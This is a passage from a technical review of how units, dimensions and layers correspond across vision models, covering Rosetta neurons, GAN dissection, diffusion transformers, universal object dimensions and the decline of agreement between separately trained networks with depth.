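where $M$ is the set of other models, $r_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the correlation with unit $j$ of model $m$, and $\tilde r_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the correlation with a random mixture of that model's units. Subtracting the second term removes any agreement that doesn't depend on single units. In the medium-sized GPT-2, only 1,253 of 98,304 units had an excess above 0.5, although the models shared an architecture and training data.

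In the small GPT-2, the share was 4.16%, or about 1,530 of its 36,864 units, so the smaller model had both a larger share and a larger number of shared units. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Pythia-160M, which is as large as the small GPT-2, had a share of only 1.26%. Still, the result shows why a minimum correlation matters. Counting the vision matches above several fixed correlations would show whether the number of close matches grows with model size or whether weaker matches account for most of the increase.

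A small group of well-matched units may also help explain why results on whole layers conflict. Khosla and Williams found that units in separately trained networks line up better than chance, even between a ResNet and a VGG network or between networks trained on different images. But Brown and colleagues found closer one-to-one matches between untrained networks than between trained ones. An average over all units can hide a few good matches. If 2% of units match a partner with a score of 0.9 and the rest match one with a score of 0.2, the average is 0.21.

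Units in two untrained networks can also correlate highly and still produce few mutual matches. If most units respond to something simple, such as overall brightness, each will correlate well with many units in the other network, but few pairs will be each other's best match. Neither study tested this explanation.

### Where the matched units are

The algorithm compares all layers with one another, and in the OpenCLIP models it found matched units at many depths, not only among early edge detectors. The matches were spread unevenly. They were more concentrated in the early layers of the 300-million-parameter model, but models of other sizes had different distributions, with no consistent peak.

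These distributions show where the matches are, but not how strongly the matched neurons correlate at each depth. An early layer and a late one could have the same number of mutual neighbours, even with correlations near 0.9 in the early layer and 0.3 in the late one.

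## Do image generators and image classifiers share units?

Both Rosetta studies mostly paired an image generator with a network that takes images as input, such as a classifier. The generator in a GAN turns a latent code (a list of random numbers) into an image and can't take a photograph as input. Researchers can therefore compare it with a classifier only on images it generates, which leaves out anything it can't produce. Two GANs can't be compared directly because there is no simple way to make both produce the same image.

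### Object units in a generator

*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) first studied generators on their own, dissecting Progressive GANs that were each trained to produce one kind of scene, such as churches or living rooms. Generated images have no labels, so the researchers used a segmentation network to label them. They chose the activation threshold separately for each unit and concept, so the overlap scores aren't comparable with those reported for classifiers.

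In a dining-room generator, one unit matched tables with an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.34, even though the tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint. Of the layer's 512 units, 31 matched tables or parts of tables. In a living-room generator, 65 of 512 units matched sofas, one of them with an IoU of 0.29. People looked at the top images for each of the 512 living-room units and agreed on a description for 201 units. Dissection gave confident labels to 154 of those 201, and people accepted 149 of the labels.

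The first of the living-room generator's 14 convolutional layers had almost no object units. Layers 4 to 7 had many, and units from layer 10 onwards matched materials, edges and colours. After the first few layers, this order is roughly the reverse of a classifier's.

### Switching units off and on

A unit that is active wherever the image shows a tree might not be what makes the generator draw the tree. To find out, Bau and colleagues changed the units and looked at the image. Setting a group of units $U$ to zero gives one image, $x_{\text{off}}$. Setting them to their typical values for an object $c$ gives another, $x_{\text{on}}$. The average causal effect of the group is

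$$\delta_{U\to c} = \mathbb{E}\big[s_c(x_{\text{on}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[s_c(x_{\text{off}})\big]$$

where $s_c$ measures how much of the object the segmentation network finds at the positions concerned. There are about $4 \times 10^{35}$ ways to choose 20 units out of 512, far too many to try. The researchers instead gave every unit a weight between 0 and 1 for how strongly to change it, adjusted the weights to increase the effect, and kept the 20 units with the largest weights.

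In a network that generates images of conference rooms, switching off 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on the units chosen. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms, and sometimes a painting took their place.

Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned that the scene must contain it, as with chairs in a conference room. Redundancy could also explain the result, since switching off 20 units may not be enough if 60 can produce a chair. Switching off larger groups of units would help tell these explanations apart.

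Adding objects also depended on the surroundings. When the researchers switched on 20 door units at one position in a church scene, a door appeared if the position was on a building, and its size, style and orientation suited that building. No door appeared if the position was in the sky or on a tree. Switching on the units also had a weaker effect on later layers in those places, so the later layers apparently suppress a door that doesn't fit.

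Switching off 20 units doesn't generally damage the image. In a separate experiment, switching off 20 units that produced visible flaws improved the FID score of the affected images from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17.

These experiments show that the generator uses particular units to draw particular objects, but not that a classifier has the same units, because two units labeled with the same object can respond to different examples of that object.

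### From a classifier's activations to a generated image

*Rosetta Neurons* connects the two kinds of network by using a classifier's activations to steer a generator. The method runs an image $I$ through the classifier and searches for a latent code $z$ that gives the generator's matched units similar activation maps:

$$\min_z\; -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(j,k)\in M}\rho\big(G_j(z),\,D_k(I)\big) + \alpha R(z)$$

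Here $M$ is the set of matched pairs, $G_j(z)$ is the map of generator unit $j$, $D_k(I)$ is the map of the matched classifier unit $k$, and $\rho$ measures how well the two maps agree across positions. The term $R(z)$ penalises extreme codes. The weights of both networks stay fixed.

One use of the matched units is inversion, finding a code that makes the generator reproduce a given photograph. The usual approach minimises a perceptual loss, which is the difference between the photograph and the generated image in the features of a trained network. Dravid and colleagues added the matched units to this loss and tested StyleGAN-XL on 5,000 ImageNet photographs.

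| Guidance | PSNR (higher is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual loss only | 13.99 | 0.340 | 0.48 |
| With matches to a DINO ResNet-50 | 15.06 | 0.360 | 0.45 |
| With matches to a CLIP ResNet-50 | 15.20 | 0.362 | 0.44 |
| With matches across all the networks | 15.42 | 0.365 | 0.46 |

PSNR measures pixel error on a logarithmic scale. Its rise from 13.99 to 15.42 means that mean squared error fell by about 28%, and the typical pixel error fell from 20% to 17% of the brightness range. The copies improved but were still rough. SSIM, which compares local structure, rose slightly. LPIPS, a perceptual distance, changed little, perhaps because the baseline already minimises a similar distance.

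The researchers think the matched units help by constraining the layout in the generator's early layers. If so, other layout constraints might help too. The comparison didn't include randomly paired units, so it doesn't show how much of the gain depends on how well the units match.

The matched units can also carry a pose from one animal to another. The researchers ran photographs of dogs through a recognition network and searched for codes in a StyleGAN2 trained only on cats. The search produced cats in the dogs' poses. It never compared pixels, so the pose had to come through matched units, such as those for noses, ears and contours. The method also worked with sketches and cartoons.

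To remove a single element, the researchers set one or two of the generator's matched maps to their lowest value and searched for a code that fitted the edited maps. This emptied a glass of beer, reduced the flow of a fountain and took the food off a plate.

### Why this is better evidence than correlation

Correlations are measured on a fixed set of images, in which several things may always appear together. Searching for new images can separate them. The researchers searched for images that fitted just one matched pair, starting from several random codes, and found that a unit that might have detected hats responded to red. They also tested the pairs, which they had found using generated cats, on photographs of dogs. The pairs were still useful, although the generator had never produced a dog.

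The edits are weaker evidence about what a single unit does. Bau and colleagues set units directly, but Dravid and colleagues found that this caused visible flaws in large, varied GANs, so they changed the latent code instead, which can change every unit in the generator. The beer may therefore have disappeared because other units changed along with the matched one.

The edits also did not test the classifier's units, which supplied a target but were not switched off to see whether the classifier then failed to recognise the beer. Bau and colleagues later ran a similar test on ski resorts, but not with units matched to a generator. A fuller test would switch off both units in a matched pair, each in its own network, and check whether the generator stops drawing what the classifier stops recognising.

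Matching units wouldn't show that the two networks compute the feature in the same way. A classifier detects a nose by combining edges and shading, whereas a generator starts with a coarse plan and uses a nose unit to produce edges and shading. The two units can respond at the same location even though the steps that lead to them have little in common.

### Why diffusion models were harder to match

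Diffusion models produce an image by removing noise over many steps. In a common version, the network receives a mixture of an image $x$ and random noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x + t\,\epsilon$$

and learns to predict the direction from one to the other. Generation starts at $t = 1$, which is pure noise, and ends at $t = 0$. A GAN's unit has one activation map per image, but a diffusion model's unit has one for every step, and there can be 250 steps.

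The 2023 matching method failed on these models. Dravid and colleagues guessed that this was because each step receives a noisy image that already contains much of the result. That image may determine the step's output more than any single unit does. Units would then refine a picture instead of creating its parts, and few would represent a particular thing.

The 2026 study *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* avoided the problem by using one-step diffusion transformers, in which each unit again has a single map. The five generators were three pMF models and two larger models, Sana (1.6 billion parameters) and FLUX.2 Klein (4 billion). The researchers paired all five with OpenCLIP and Pixio models of similar size, and also paired the pMF models with DINOv2. The generators had units that matched units in all three families.

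This success fits the 2023 guess but doesn't confirm it, because besides changing the number of steps, the new study used different generators and about 30 times as many images. When the researchers varied the number of images for one pair of models, the set of matches became stable only as that number approached 50,000. Applying the same method to a multi-step model and a one-step version of it would isolate the effect of the number of steps.

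Researchers could also compare two diffusion models directly, without a classifier in between. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), independently trained diffusion models can produce nearly the same image from the same noise, so their units could be matched step by step. If few units matched even then, the difference between generating and recognising images could not be the main obstacle to matching units.

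A unit's meaning may also change between denoising steps. *SharedSAE* (2026) describes this problem for sparse autoencoders. Separate autoencoders for each layer of a diffusion model fit that layer well but don't show which features correspond across layers, so *SharedSAE* trains one autoencoder on several layers and all denoising steps.

### Agreement by layer and noise level

A multi-step diffusion model is in one respect easier to compare with a classifier than a GAN is, because it takes an image as input. Researchers can add noise to a photograph, run it through the network and record the activations in every layer. The studies that do this measure representational similarity or train probes, so they compare whole layers rather than single units.

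Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Alignment for Generation*, compared a 28-layer diffusion transformer called SiT with DINOv2. Their measure, CKNNA, is a local version of CKA. It replaces $h_{KL}$ with

$$\frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\,\bar K_{ij}\,\bar L_{ij}$$

where $\bar K$ and $\bar L$ are the centred similarity tables, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is 1 if image $j$ is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of image $i$ in both networks and 0 otherwise. With $k = 10$ and 10,000 images, at most 0.1% of the pairs count. CKNNA therefore tests whether two networks agree about an image's closest relatives and ignores how they arrange the rest. The choice of $k$ and the number of images affect which pairs count, so scores from different set-ups aren't directly comparable.

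SiT agreed only weakly with DINOv2, though larger models and longer training increased the agreement. MoCo v3, another self-supervised recognition network, agreed with DINOv2 more than SiT did, and a masked autoencoder agreed less. So a network trained to generate images can be closer to DINOv2 than one trained to learn features for recognition.

A linear probe for ImageNet classes performed best at layer 20 of SiT and quickly got worse in later layers. *LayerSync* (Haghighi, van Delft and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern using probes and CKA to DINOv2, and divided the layers into three groups. The first handles local features, the second handles global ones, and the last turns the result back into an image. The early and middle layers of a diffusion transformer thus follow the same order as a classifier, from local patterns to objects, while its last layers resemble those of a GAN.

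*Evaluating the Representation Space of Diffusion Models via Self-Supervised Principles* (2026) notes that diffusion features often work best at an intermediate noise level. In *Should We Skip Diffusion?* (2026), probes on transformers did best with only a little noise, at $t = 0.05$ for one design and $t = 0.15$ for another. A plausible reason is that heavy noise hides the object, while a nearly clean image leaves little for the network to work out.

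Other experiments train the generator to produce this agreement. Yu and colleagues trained SiT to predict DINOv2's features of the clean image from the noisy one. After 400,000 training steps it reached an FID of 7.9, slightly better than the 8.3 of an ordinary SiT after 7 million. In a smaller, 24-layer model, FID was 18.8 without this added training, 12.1 when it was applied at layer 16, and 10.0 when it was applied at layer 8. The later layers seem to handle fine detail better when they aren't constrained to match DINOv2.

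Features that help recognition therefore also help generation, but they don't have to come from a recognition network. Haghighi and colleagues trained SiT's earlier layers to resemble its own later ones. After 80 passes through the data, the model's FID was 11.24, compared with 17.97 without this change.

Greater similarity to DINO doesn't always mean better images. *LoopREG* (2026) examines diffusion transformers that apply the same layers several times, and averages their similarity to DINO over five noise levels. Similarity and image quality both peaked at three passes in one model, but in another, similarity kept rising while the images got worse. The main models learned from DINO, so some of their similarity to it comes from that training.

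The two kinds of network also seem to keep different information. *MMDiff* (2026) combined the features of a diffusion transformer with those of DINOv3 and got consistently better results than either set gave alone.

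## Which high-level properties do most vision models represent?

In deep layers, the dimensions that vision networks share most widely mostly group images by meaning, putting animals, food or plants together, even though single units in those layers often match poorly. Researchers can find these shared dimensions by breaking each network's activations into dimensions and looking for the same ones in other networks. A similarity score for two networks, such as a diffusion transformer and DINOv2, measures how similarly they represent images but doesn't identify which properties they both represent.

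### How features can match when units don't

Superposition is one reason why two networks can share features but not units. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculated how much it lowers scores that compare networks unit by unit. Suppose two networks store the same uncorrelated features, and each unit combines two of them at equal strength. The first network pairs feature 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and the second pairs 2 with 3 and 4 with 5. No unit shares more than one feature with any unit in the other network, so no correlation exceeds 0.5. If one network instead has a unit for each feature and the other mixes three features in every unit, the best correlation is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58.

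Longon and colleagues also trained pairs of tiny networks to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 units. The networks in each pair mixed their common features differently. Replacing the units with sparse autoencoder features greatly improved matches between the networks with 16 and 32 units, but worsened them with 8, perhaps because the two 8-unit networks had kept different features. In ResNet-50s trained from different random weights, the same replacement raised agreement in deep layers and lowered it at an intermediate one. Superposition therefore explains some of the poor unit matches, but probably not all.

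### Fifty dimensions from each model

In the largest study of shared dimensions, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 models, including 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers. They showed each model 22,248 photographs from THINGS, a collection of object pictures, with 12 of each of 1,854 kinds of object, and recorded the activations in the layer just before the output.

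For each model, they turned the distances between images into a table of similarities between 0 and 1:

$$S_{ij} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

Here $z_i$ is the layer's activations for image $i$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. They then approximated the table with 50 dimensions:

$$S \approx WW^\top, \qquad W \ge 0$$

Each column of $W$ is a dimension and contains a weight of zero or more for every photograph. Because all the models processed the same photographs, their dimensions can be compared directly, even if the models have different numbers of units.

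The method doesn't allow negative numbers, which rules out most rotations. If one photograph has the weights (1, 0) and another has (0, 1), rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). This rotation keeps the similarities the same but makes one weight negative, so it isn't allowed.

To compare two models, Mahner and colleagues matched their dimensions one to one, using the squared cosine similarity $s$ of the weights. Lists of positive numbers always overlap a little, so they also shuffled the photographs in one model 1,000 times and found the score $a$ that only 5% of the shuffled matches exceeded. The universality of a dimension is its average adjusted score over the $M-1$ other models:

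$$U = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m'} \max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{s_{m'} - a_{m'}}{1 - a_{m'}}\Big)$$

If a pair scores 0.4 and the shuffled threshold is 0.1, for example, the adjusted score is 0.3/0.9, or 0.33.

### How widely models share them

The 8,100 dimensions scored between 0.0003 and 0.54, with an average of about 0.2, so even the most universal dimension is far from identical across models. Repeating the factorisation on the same model from different starting points gave a median score of 0.84, which serves as a ceiling, though retraining the model itself would probably give a lower one.

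An average also doesn't show how evenly the models share a dimension. A dimension could score 0.54 by matching moderately well in every model, or by matching at the ceiling in about two-thirds of them and not at all in the rest.

The dimensions of untrained networks averaged 0.047 when compared with those of the trained models, not much above the 0.030 for random noise. But they averaged 0.223 when compared with one another, slightly more than the trained models did. Agreement within a group of networks is therefore not evidence that they learned anything. The more important result is that the trained models agree on different dimensions from the untrained ones.

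### What the shared dimensions contain

Mahner and colleagues grouped the 8,100 dimensions into 1,059 clusters and showed people the 64 top photographs for one dimension from each cluster. The raters decided whether the photographs had a concept in common ("semantic"), an appearance ("visual"), both or neither. These examples cover the four labels:

| Universality | Raters' label | Top photographs |
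|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Semantic | Prepared food, often on white plates or in bowls |
| 0.29 | Both | Plants, flowers and fruit, mostly green |
| 0.15 | Visual | Round objects such as dials and wheels |
| 0.01 | Neither | Animals, food, tools and people with no common theme |

Raters labelled 78% of the least universal dimensions neither visual nor semantic, compared with only 4% of the most universal ones. They labelled 80% of the most universal dimensions "semantic" or "both". The share of purely visual dimensions hardly changed with universality. Most dimensions are not conceptual, however, and raters labelled only 19% of all the dimensions they saw as purely semantic.

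The "neither" label may cover some clear features. Each set of 64 photographs included at most one of each kind of object. A dimension for pianos alone would have shown one piano and 63 other things, so raters could easily have missed the pattern. A typical rater also matched the majority label only 67% of the time.

Two checks that don't depend on the raters gave the same result. Embeddings of the objects' names, taken from a language model, predicted the weights of universal dimensions better than those of model-specific ones (a correlation of 0.62 between universality and the quality of the prediction). Simple image statistics such as brightness and edges showed no such relationship. The other check measured how much of a dimension's variance lies between kinds of object rather than between photographs of the same kind. In the most universal tenth of dimensions, about 78% of the variance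 was between kinds, while in the least universal tenth about 71% was within them. (A figure caption in the paper has "within" for both, but the text and the definition of the measure support "between" for the first.)

The penultimate layer of a classifier feeds directly into its labels, so it might represent categories more strongly than other layers do. Mahner and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis at relative depths of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The average score fell with depth, but at every depth universal dimensions were easier to interpret and more semantic than model-specific ones. The correlation with semantic content rose from 0.26 at the earliest depth to 0.61 at the penultimate layer. At the earliest depth, raters called only 3% of dimensions semantic and 14% both semantic and visual.

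Model-specific dimensions also contribute to how a model arranges the photographs. When the researchers removed one dimension at a time and measured how much worse the rest reproduced the similarity table, the loss was almost unrelated to the dimension's universality (a median correlation of 0.08 within models). A large part of each model's arrangement is therefore specific to that model, and people mostly can't say what that part represents.

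### Does the design of a model matter?

Neither larger nor more accurate models had more universal dimensions. Mahner and colleagues also compared groups of models that differed mainly in one respect. In the table, $\omega^2$ estimates the share of the variation between models that the difference explains, and $g$ is the gap between two groups in standard deviations. The $p$-values are corrected for multiple tests.

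| What differed | Models | Estimated effect | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 | $\omega^2 = 0.07$ | 0.33 |
| Type of visual task (Taskonomy) | 23 | $\omega^2 = 0.60$ | < 0.001 |
| Contrastive or other self-supervised training | 10 | $g = 1.76$ | 0.065 |
| Training with captions, without them, or both | 9 | $\omega^2 = 0.38$ | 0.43 |
| Smaller or larger version of ImageNet | 12 | $g = -0.18$ | > 0.99 |

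They conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality. That is fair for architecture and size, but too strong for the training objective. Two of the three comparisons of objectives have large estimated effects but include only nine or ten models, so the objective may still make a real difference.

The third comparison did find a difference among the Taskonomy models, a set of ResNet-50s trained on the same images for different tasks. Those trained to classify objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on geometry or simple image processing. The average for each type of task was between 0.05 and 0.12, well below the median of 0.22 for the full set of models. Training on a narrow task can evidently leave a network with few of the common dimensions.

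### Shared dimensions and the brain

If models share these dimensions because the visual world has that structure, animals should share them too. Mahner and colleagues tested this with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, in two macaques that had seen the same photographs. Models with more universal dimensions predicted the neurons' activity better (a correlation of 0.74). They also better predicted which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out (0.76).

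These correlations might partly reflect the contrast between general-purpose models and narrowly trained ones. A comparison within each model avoids that problem. The more universal half of a model's dimensions predicted people's choices 42% of the time and the other half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. The more universal half also predicted the macaque neurons better. The difference is consistent, but small for human choices.

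Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, had already found a similar link with the human brain, using a looser measure. They took the principal components of each layer, more than 200,000 in total, and tried to predict each component $d$ from the activations of every other network by linear regression:

$$U_d = \mathrm{median}_j\ r_{d,j}$$

Here $r_{d,j}$ is the correlation, on held-out images, between the component's actual values and those predicted from network $j$. This is a subspace-level match, which helps explain why some of their scores came close to 1, while Mahner and colleagues, who matched dimensions one to one, found none above 0.54.

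Chen and Bonner used three sets of trained networks, which varied in their random starting weights, their architecture or their task. In every set, most components scored near zero for universality, and a small group scored very high. Chen and Bonner then predicted the same components from brain scans of eight people who had viewed 872 photographs. More universal components also tended to be easier to predict from the scans, with correlations between universality and brain similarity of 0.61 to 0.68.

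Variance explains part of this link, because components with large variance tend to be both more universal and easier to predict. Controlling for a component's variance rank lowered the correlations to between 0.29 and 0.40. Untrained networks also had universal components, but the brain scans predicted these much less accurately.

Chen and Bonner also reduced each network to its five or ten most universal components, and its representational similarity to the visual cortex hardly changed or rose slightly. High-variance components dominate such similarity scores, so a comparison with each network's ten highest-variance components would show how much universality adds.

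### One dictionary for several models

In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained a single sparse autoencoder on three models together, rather than finding dimensions in each model and matching them afterwards. It used the final layers of DINOv2, SigLIP (trained on images and captions) and a ViT trained on labels. At each training step, it encoded one model's activations as a few of 6,144 concepts and was trained to reconstruct all three models' activations from them. More than 1,000 concepts were active about equally often in the three models. The top 100 or so were active in all three at once 50% to 80% of the time. They ranged from yellow, blue and curves to dog faces, bolts and the open jaws of animals. A few concepts were active only in DINOv2, including converging perspective lines and surfaces that slope uphill.

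The training favours shared concepts, because they reduce the error for three models instead of one. Only 23% to 38% of the concepts had a close counterpart in an autoencoder trained on one of the models alone. Some of the rest may be real features that separate training misses, and others may be compromises between models. Each concept also still has a separate direction in each model. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, used one common set of directions for the same three kinds of model, plus a private set for each. The common set alone explained 54% of the variance, and adding the private sets raised this to 60%. But their method rewards the common set for reconstructing as much as it can on its own, so these figures don't measure how much the models would share without that reward.

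Thasarathan and colleagues found that the most widely shared concepts were also the most important for reconstruction, whereas Mahner and colleagues found almost no such relationship. The disagreement may come from how sharing and importance were measured. A concept that is active on more image patches has more chances to be active in all three models at once. It also has a higher average activation, which raises its measured importance.

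### Do the methods favour categories?

The choice of photographs could bias the results. In THINGS, every kind of object appears 12 times, usually in the centre of the picture, while lighting and viewpoint vary unsystematically. Mahner and colleagues repeated their analysis on ObjectNet, which shows objects in cluttered scenes and from unusual angles. The ranking of the models stayed similar (a correlation of 0.81), but this doesn't show that the content of the shared dimensions stayed the same. They also tried to measure universality within single kinds of object, where differences between categories can't contribute to the scores, but 12 photographs of each kind were too few to distinguish the scores from chance.

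Chen and Bonner's results are better evidence on this point because their photographs show everyday scenes with several objects. In the penultimate layers of their varied-task networks, the 100 most universal components still grouped images of people, sports, animals and food. Image similarity in these components also correlated with the similarity of the images' captions (0.37). The correlation was zero for the 100 least universal components and 0.05 for the most universal components in untrained networks. Shared semantic dimensions therefore don't depend on object-centred photographs.

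The small number of dimensions is harder to dismiss, because fifty dimensions can't represent 1,854 kinds of object separately, and broad groups such as food are an efficient choice. The similarity formula also favours clusters. Mahner and colleagues usually set $\sigma$ to between 0.4 and 0.5 times the median distance between images, which gives two photographs at the median distance a similarity of only 0.04 to 0.14, so the table mostly records which photographs lie close together.

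The models ranked almost the same with 10, 30 or 100 dimensions instead of 50, but this is again weak evidence about what the dimensions represent. The joint autoencoder had 6,144 concepts, and the shared ones included colours and curves, even in final layers. It also worked on image patches, which suit local features better than whole photographs do. A larger set of dimensions might well reveal more shared visual properties without casting doubt on the semantic ones.

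Overlapping training data remains the most serious concern. Universality depends on which models are compared, and a large share of the 162 learned from ImageNet. A high score could partly mean that a dimension is typical of networks trained on ImageNet. Leaving out models with related architectures changed the scores only moderately, but that doesn't remove the overlap in training images. All the networks in Chen and Bonner's varied-architecture and varied-task sets also learned from ImageNet.

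Both studies also examined four networks with the same design and objective but different training images. Mahner and colleagues' average score was 0.056 for the network trained only on faces, 0.086 for the one trained on scenes, and 0.102 and 0.106 for the two trained on varied objects. The face network's dimensions were hardly more universal than those of untrained networks. In a preliminary analysis, Chen and Bonner found that the four networks still had some strongly shared components, and that these were the most brain-like. Chen and Bonner's looser measure could detect information that two networks share even if their dimensions divide it up differently.

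Seven CLIP models trained on different collections of web images had unusually similar universality scores. This suggests that the exact dataset matters little once it is broad enough, although large web collections probably contain similar kinds of pictures. A stricter test would score each model only against models trained on other datasets, then ask raters to label the dimensions that still recur.

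## Does agreement between models weaken with depth?

In layer-by-layer comparisons, vision networks usually agree most near the input and less with depth, though the size of the decline depends on the measure and the images. This may be surprising, because the dimensions that most networks share are largely semantic, and object units are most common in deep layers.

### The same network trained twice

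Kapoor and colleagues made the most thorough comparison by layer. They trained pairs of ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-16 and VGG-19 networks on ImageNet. The two networks in each pair had the same design but different random seeds. If $X$ and $Y$ hold their activations in one layer, the method looks for the matrix $M$ that best turns one into the other:

$$\min_M \lVert Y - XM\rVert_F^2$$

The score is the correlation between $Y$ and $XM$ on images not used to fit $M$. If $M$ can be any matrix, this is linear regression, which tests for a subspace-level match. If $M$ can only rotate or reflect, this is Procrustes alignment, which preserves the distances between images and so tests representational similarity. If $M$ can only reorder the units, it tests for a unit-level match. To save computation, Kapoor and colleagues used only the value at the centre of each activation map. Using a random position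 instead gave similar results.

All three scores fell with depth in all four architectures. Linear regression scored highest and reordering lowest, as expected if stricter rules make matching harder. But regression scored only slightly higher than Procrustes alignment, so most of the difference between two training runs is a rotation. Kapoor and colleagues report agreement above 0.5 in deep layers, but that can't be true of unit-level matches in every layer, because the lowest unit-level scores were between 0.20 and 0.29.

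By the Procrustes measure, agreement between trained networks was on average 2.5 times as high as between untrained ones in the first half of the layers and 5.9 times as high in the second half. Training therefore accounts for a larger share of the agreement in deep layers. The ratios exaggerate the contrast, because the untrained scores in deep layers are small. For example, if the trained scores were 0.9 in early layers and 0.6 in deep ones, training would have added about 0.5 in both.

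Kapoor and colleagues tested whether the unit-level matches depend on the units themselves by applying a random rotation to one network's activations and matching the units again. The table gives the lowest and highest layer scores for each network.

| Network | Original units | After random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.20 to 0.72 | 0.15 to 0.58 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.23 to 0.79 | 0.14 to 0.74 |
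| VGG-16 | 0.29 to 0.75 | 0.18 to 0.60 |
| VGG-19 | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.17 to 0.56 |

The original units matched better than the rotated ones in every layer, and in one ResNet-18 layer their score was three times as high. Separately trained networks therefore tend to use the same directions for their units. But the rotated scores are surprisingly high. If the units in a layer varied independently, few would still have a close match after a random rotation. A rotated score of 0.74 suggests that a few strong directions, perhaps for something like brightness, affect most units in that layer. The gap between the original and rotated scores is therefore better evidence of shared units than the original scores alone.

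Li and colleagues ran the first test of this kind in 2015. They also found the closest unit matches in the first layer, but in their networks the matches weakened after that and then partly recovered in the fifth layer.

In a ViT-Base, all three scores again fell with depth, but rotation made no difference to the unit-level score. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that the activation function explains this. A ReLU's outputs are never negative, and the only rotations or reflections that keep every non-negative vector non-negative are reorderings of the units. The GELU in a transformer doesn't impose this limit. However, Kapoor and colleagues compared class tokens, which belong to the residual stream and have no privileged basis whatever the activation function. The MLP units could still match, as the 2026 study of Rosetta neurons found.

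Kapoor and colleagues also found this decline in human brains. They compared brain scans of four people who had viewed the same 1,000 photographs, and agreement between people fell from the primary visual cortex to later visual areas.

### Shared categories, different arrangements of images

In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) looked for the source of the disagreement. They trained ten copies of All-CNN-C, a nine-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, changing only the random initial weights. All ten were about equally accurate, at 84.4% to 85.9%.

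For every layer, they measured the distance between a network's responses to each pair of 1,000 test images, 100 from each class. They then correlated one network's distances with another's and squared the result to get the share of variance the two sets had in common. The first layers agreed closely, but by the last layer the shared variance had fallen to 44% (a correlation of 0.66). In a second, seven-layer design, it fell to 71%.

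Changing the initial weights altered the deep layers about as much as training on entirely different photographs of the same classes did. Agreement between ten AlexNets trained on ImageNet showed a similar decline, to 62% in the first fully connected layer, but rose to 84% just before the output. Agreement also recovered somewhat towards the end of Li and colleagues' networks.

Mehrer and colleagues attribute the decline to the classification task, which requires a network to separate dogs from lorries but doesn't determine which dogs should be close to one another. They tested this by averaging the responses to the 100 images in each class and comparing only the distances between the ten averages, or centroids. In the last layer of All-CNN-C, the shared variance was 88% for centroids, compared with 44% for single images.

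Averaging removes noise, so it could raise agreement by itself. But averaging randomly chosen groups of images instead of classes usually gave a shared variance between 14% and 81%, below the figure for real classes. Distances within a class became less consistent with depth about as quickly as the full set of distances did. Both results support the explanation. Layers with tighter class clusters also agreed less (a correlation of −0.92), but this is weaker evidence because there are only nine layers, and anything that changes steadily with depth would produce a similar correlation.

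The All-CNN-C networks were evidently far from complete neural collapse, which would leave no differences within a class. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, moved them closer to it. With 60% of units switched off, classes clustered more tightly and the shared variance of single images rose from 44% to 65%. With 80% switched off, the clusters tightened further, but agreement between centroids fell to 74% and overall agreement fell back. So disagreement between seeds depends partly on the dropout rate, not on depth alone.

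### Agreement appears early in training

Kapoor and colleagues measured Procrustes alignment between networks after each of the first ten epochs and found that nearly all of the increase came in the first, long before accuracy stopped improving. They found the same pattern when they compared partly trained networks with a fully trained one. If the demands of the task pushed networks towards one solution, agreement should have kept growing as they approached it.

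Mehrer and colleagues found that agreement between networks in the last layer of All-CNN-C was highest after the first epoch and then fell as accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.91 between the two. From about the 50th epoch, each network stayed on its own path. Kapoor and colleagues' scores mostly levelled off instead. This difference isn't surprising, since the two studies used different measures and datasets, but neither found that the later stages of training increased agreement between networks.

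Kapoor and colleagues conclude that image statistics and architecture drive convergence more than the final solution does, which would count against contravariance theory. The timing is good evidence that networks don't slowly approach a common solution. But it doesn't separate the effect of the images from that of the task, because a network trained on labels also learns from the labels in the first epoch. Guth and Ménard separated these effects better by comparing true and random labels, and they found that the task did affect what the networks learned.

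Kapoor and colleagues also note that their measures may miss small changes late in training. High-variance directions contribute most to a Procrustes fit, so two networks could keep converging or diverging in low-variance directions with little effect on the score.

### Unfamiliar images

Kapoor and colleagues tested their ImageNet networks on 17 sets of altered or unusual pictures to see whether agreement between the networks persists when the images change. The sets included sketches, silhouettes, photographs with added noise or reduced contrast, and photographs in which the texture of one object covers the shape of another.

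Early layers agreed about as well on these pictures as on ordinary photographs, but deep layers agreed less. In the deep layers, networks also agreed most on the sets they classified most accurately. This relationship was nearly absent in the first layers and strengthened steadily with depth. A ResNet-50 trained with MoCo, a self-supervised method, showed the same loss of agreement in deep layers, so the loss can occur without training labels.

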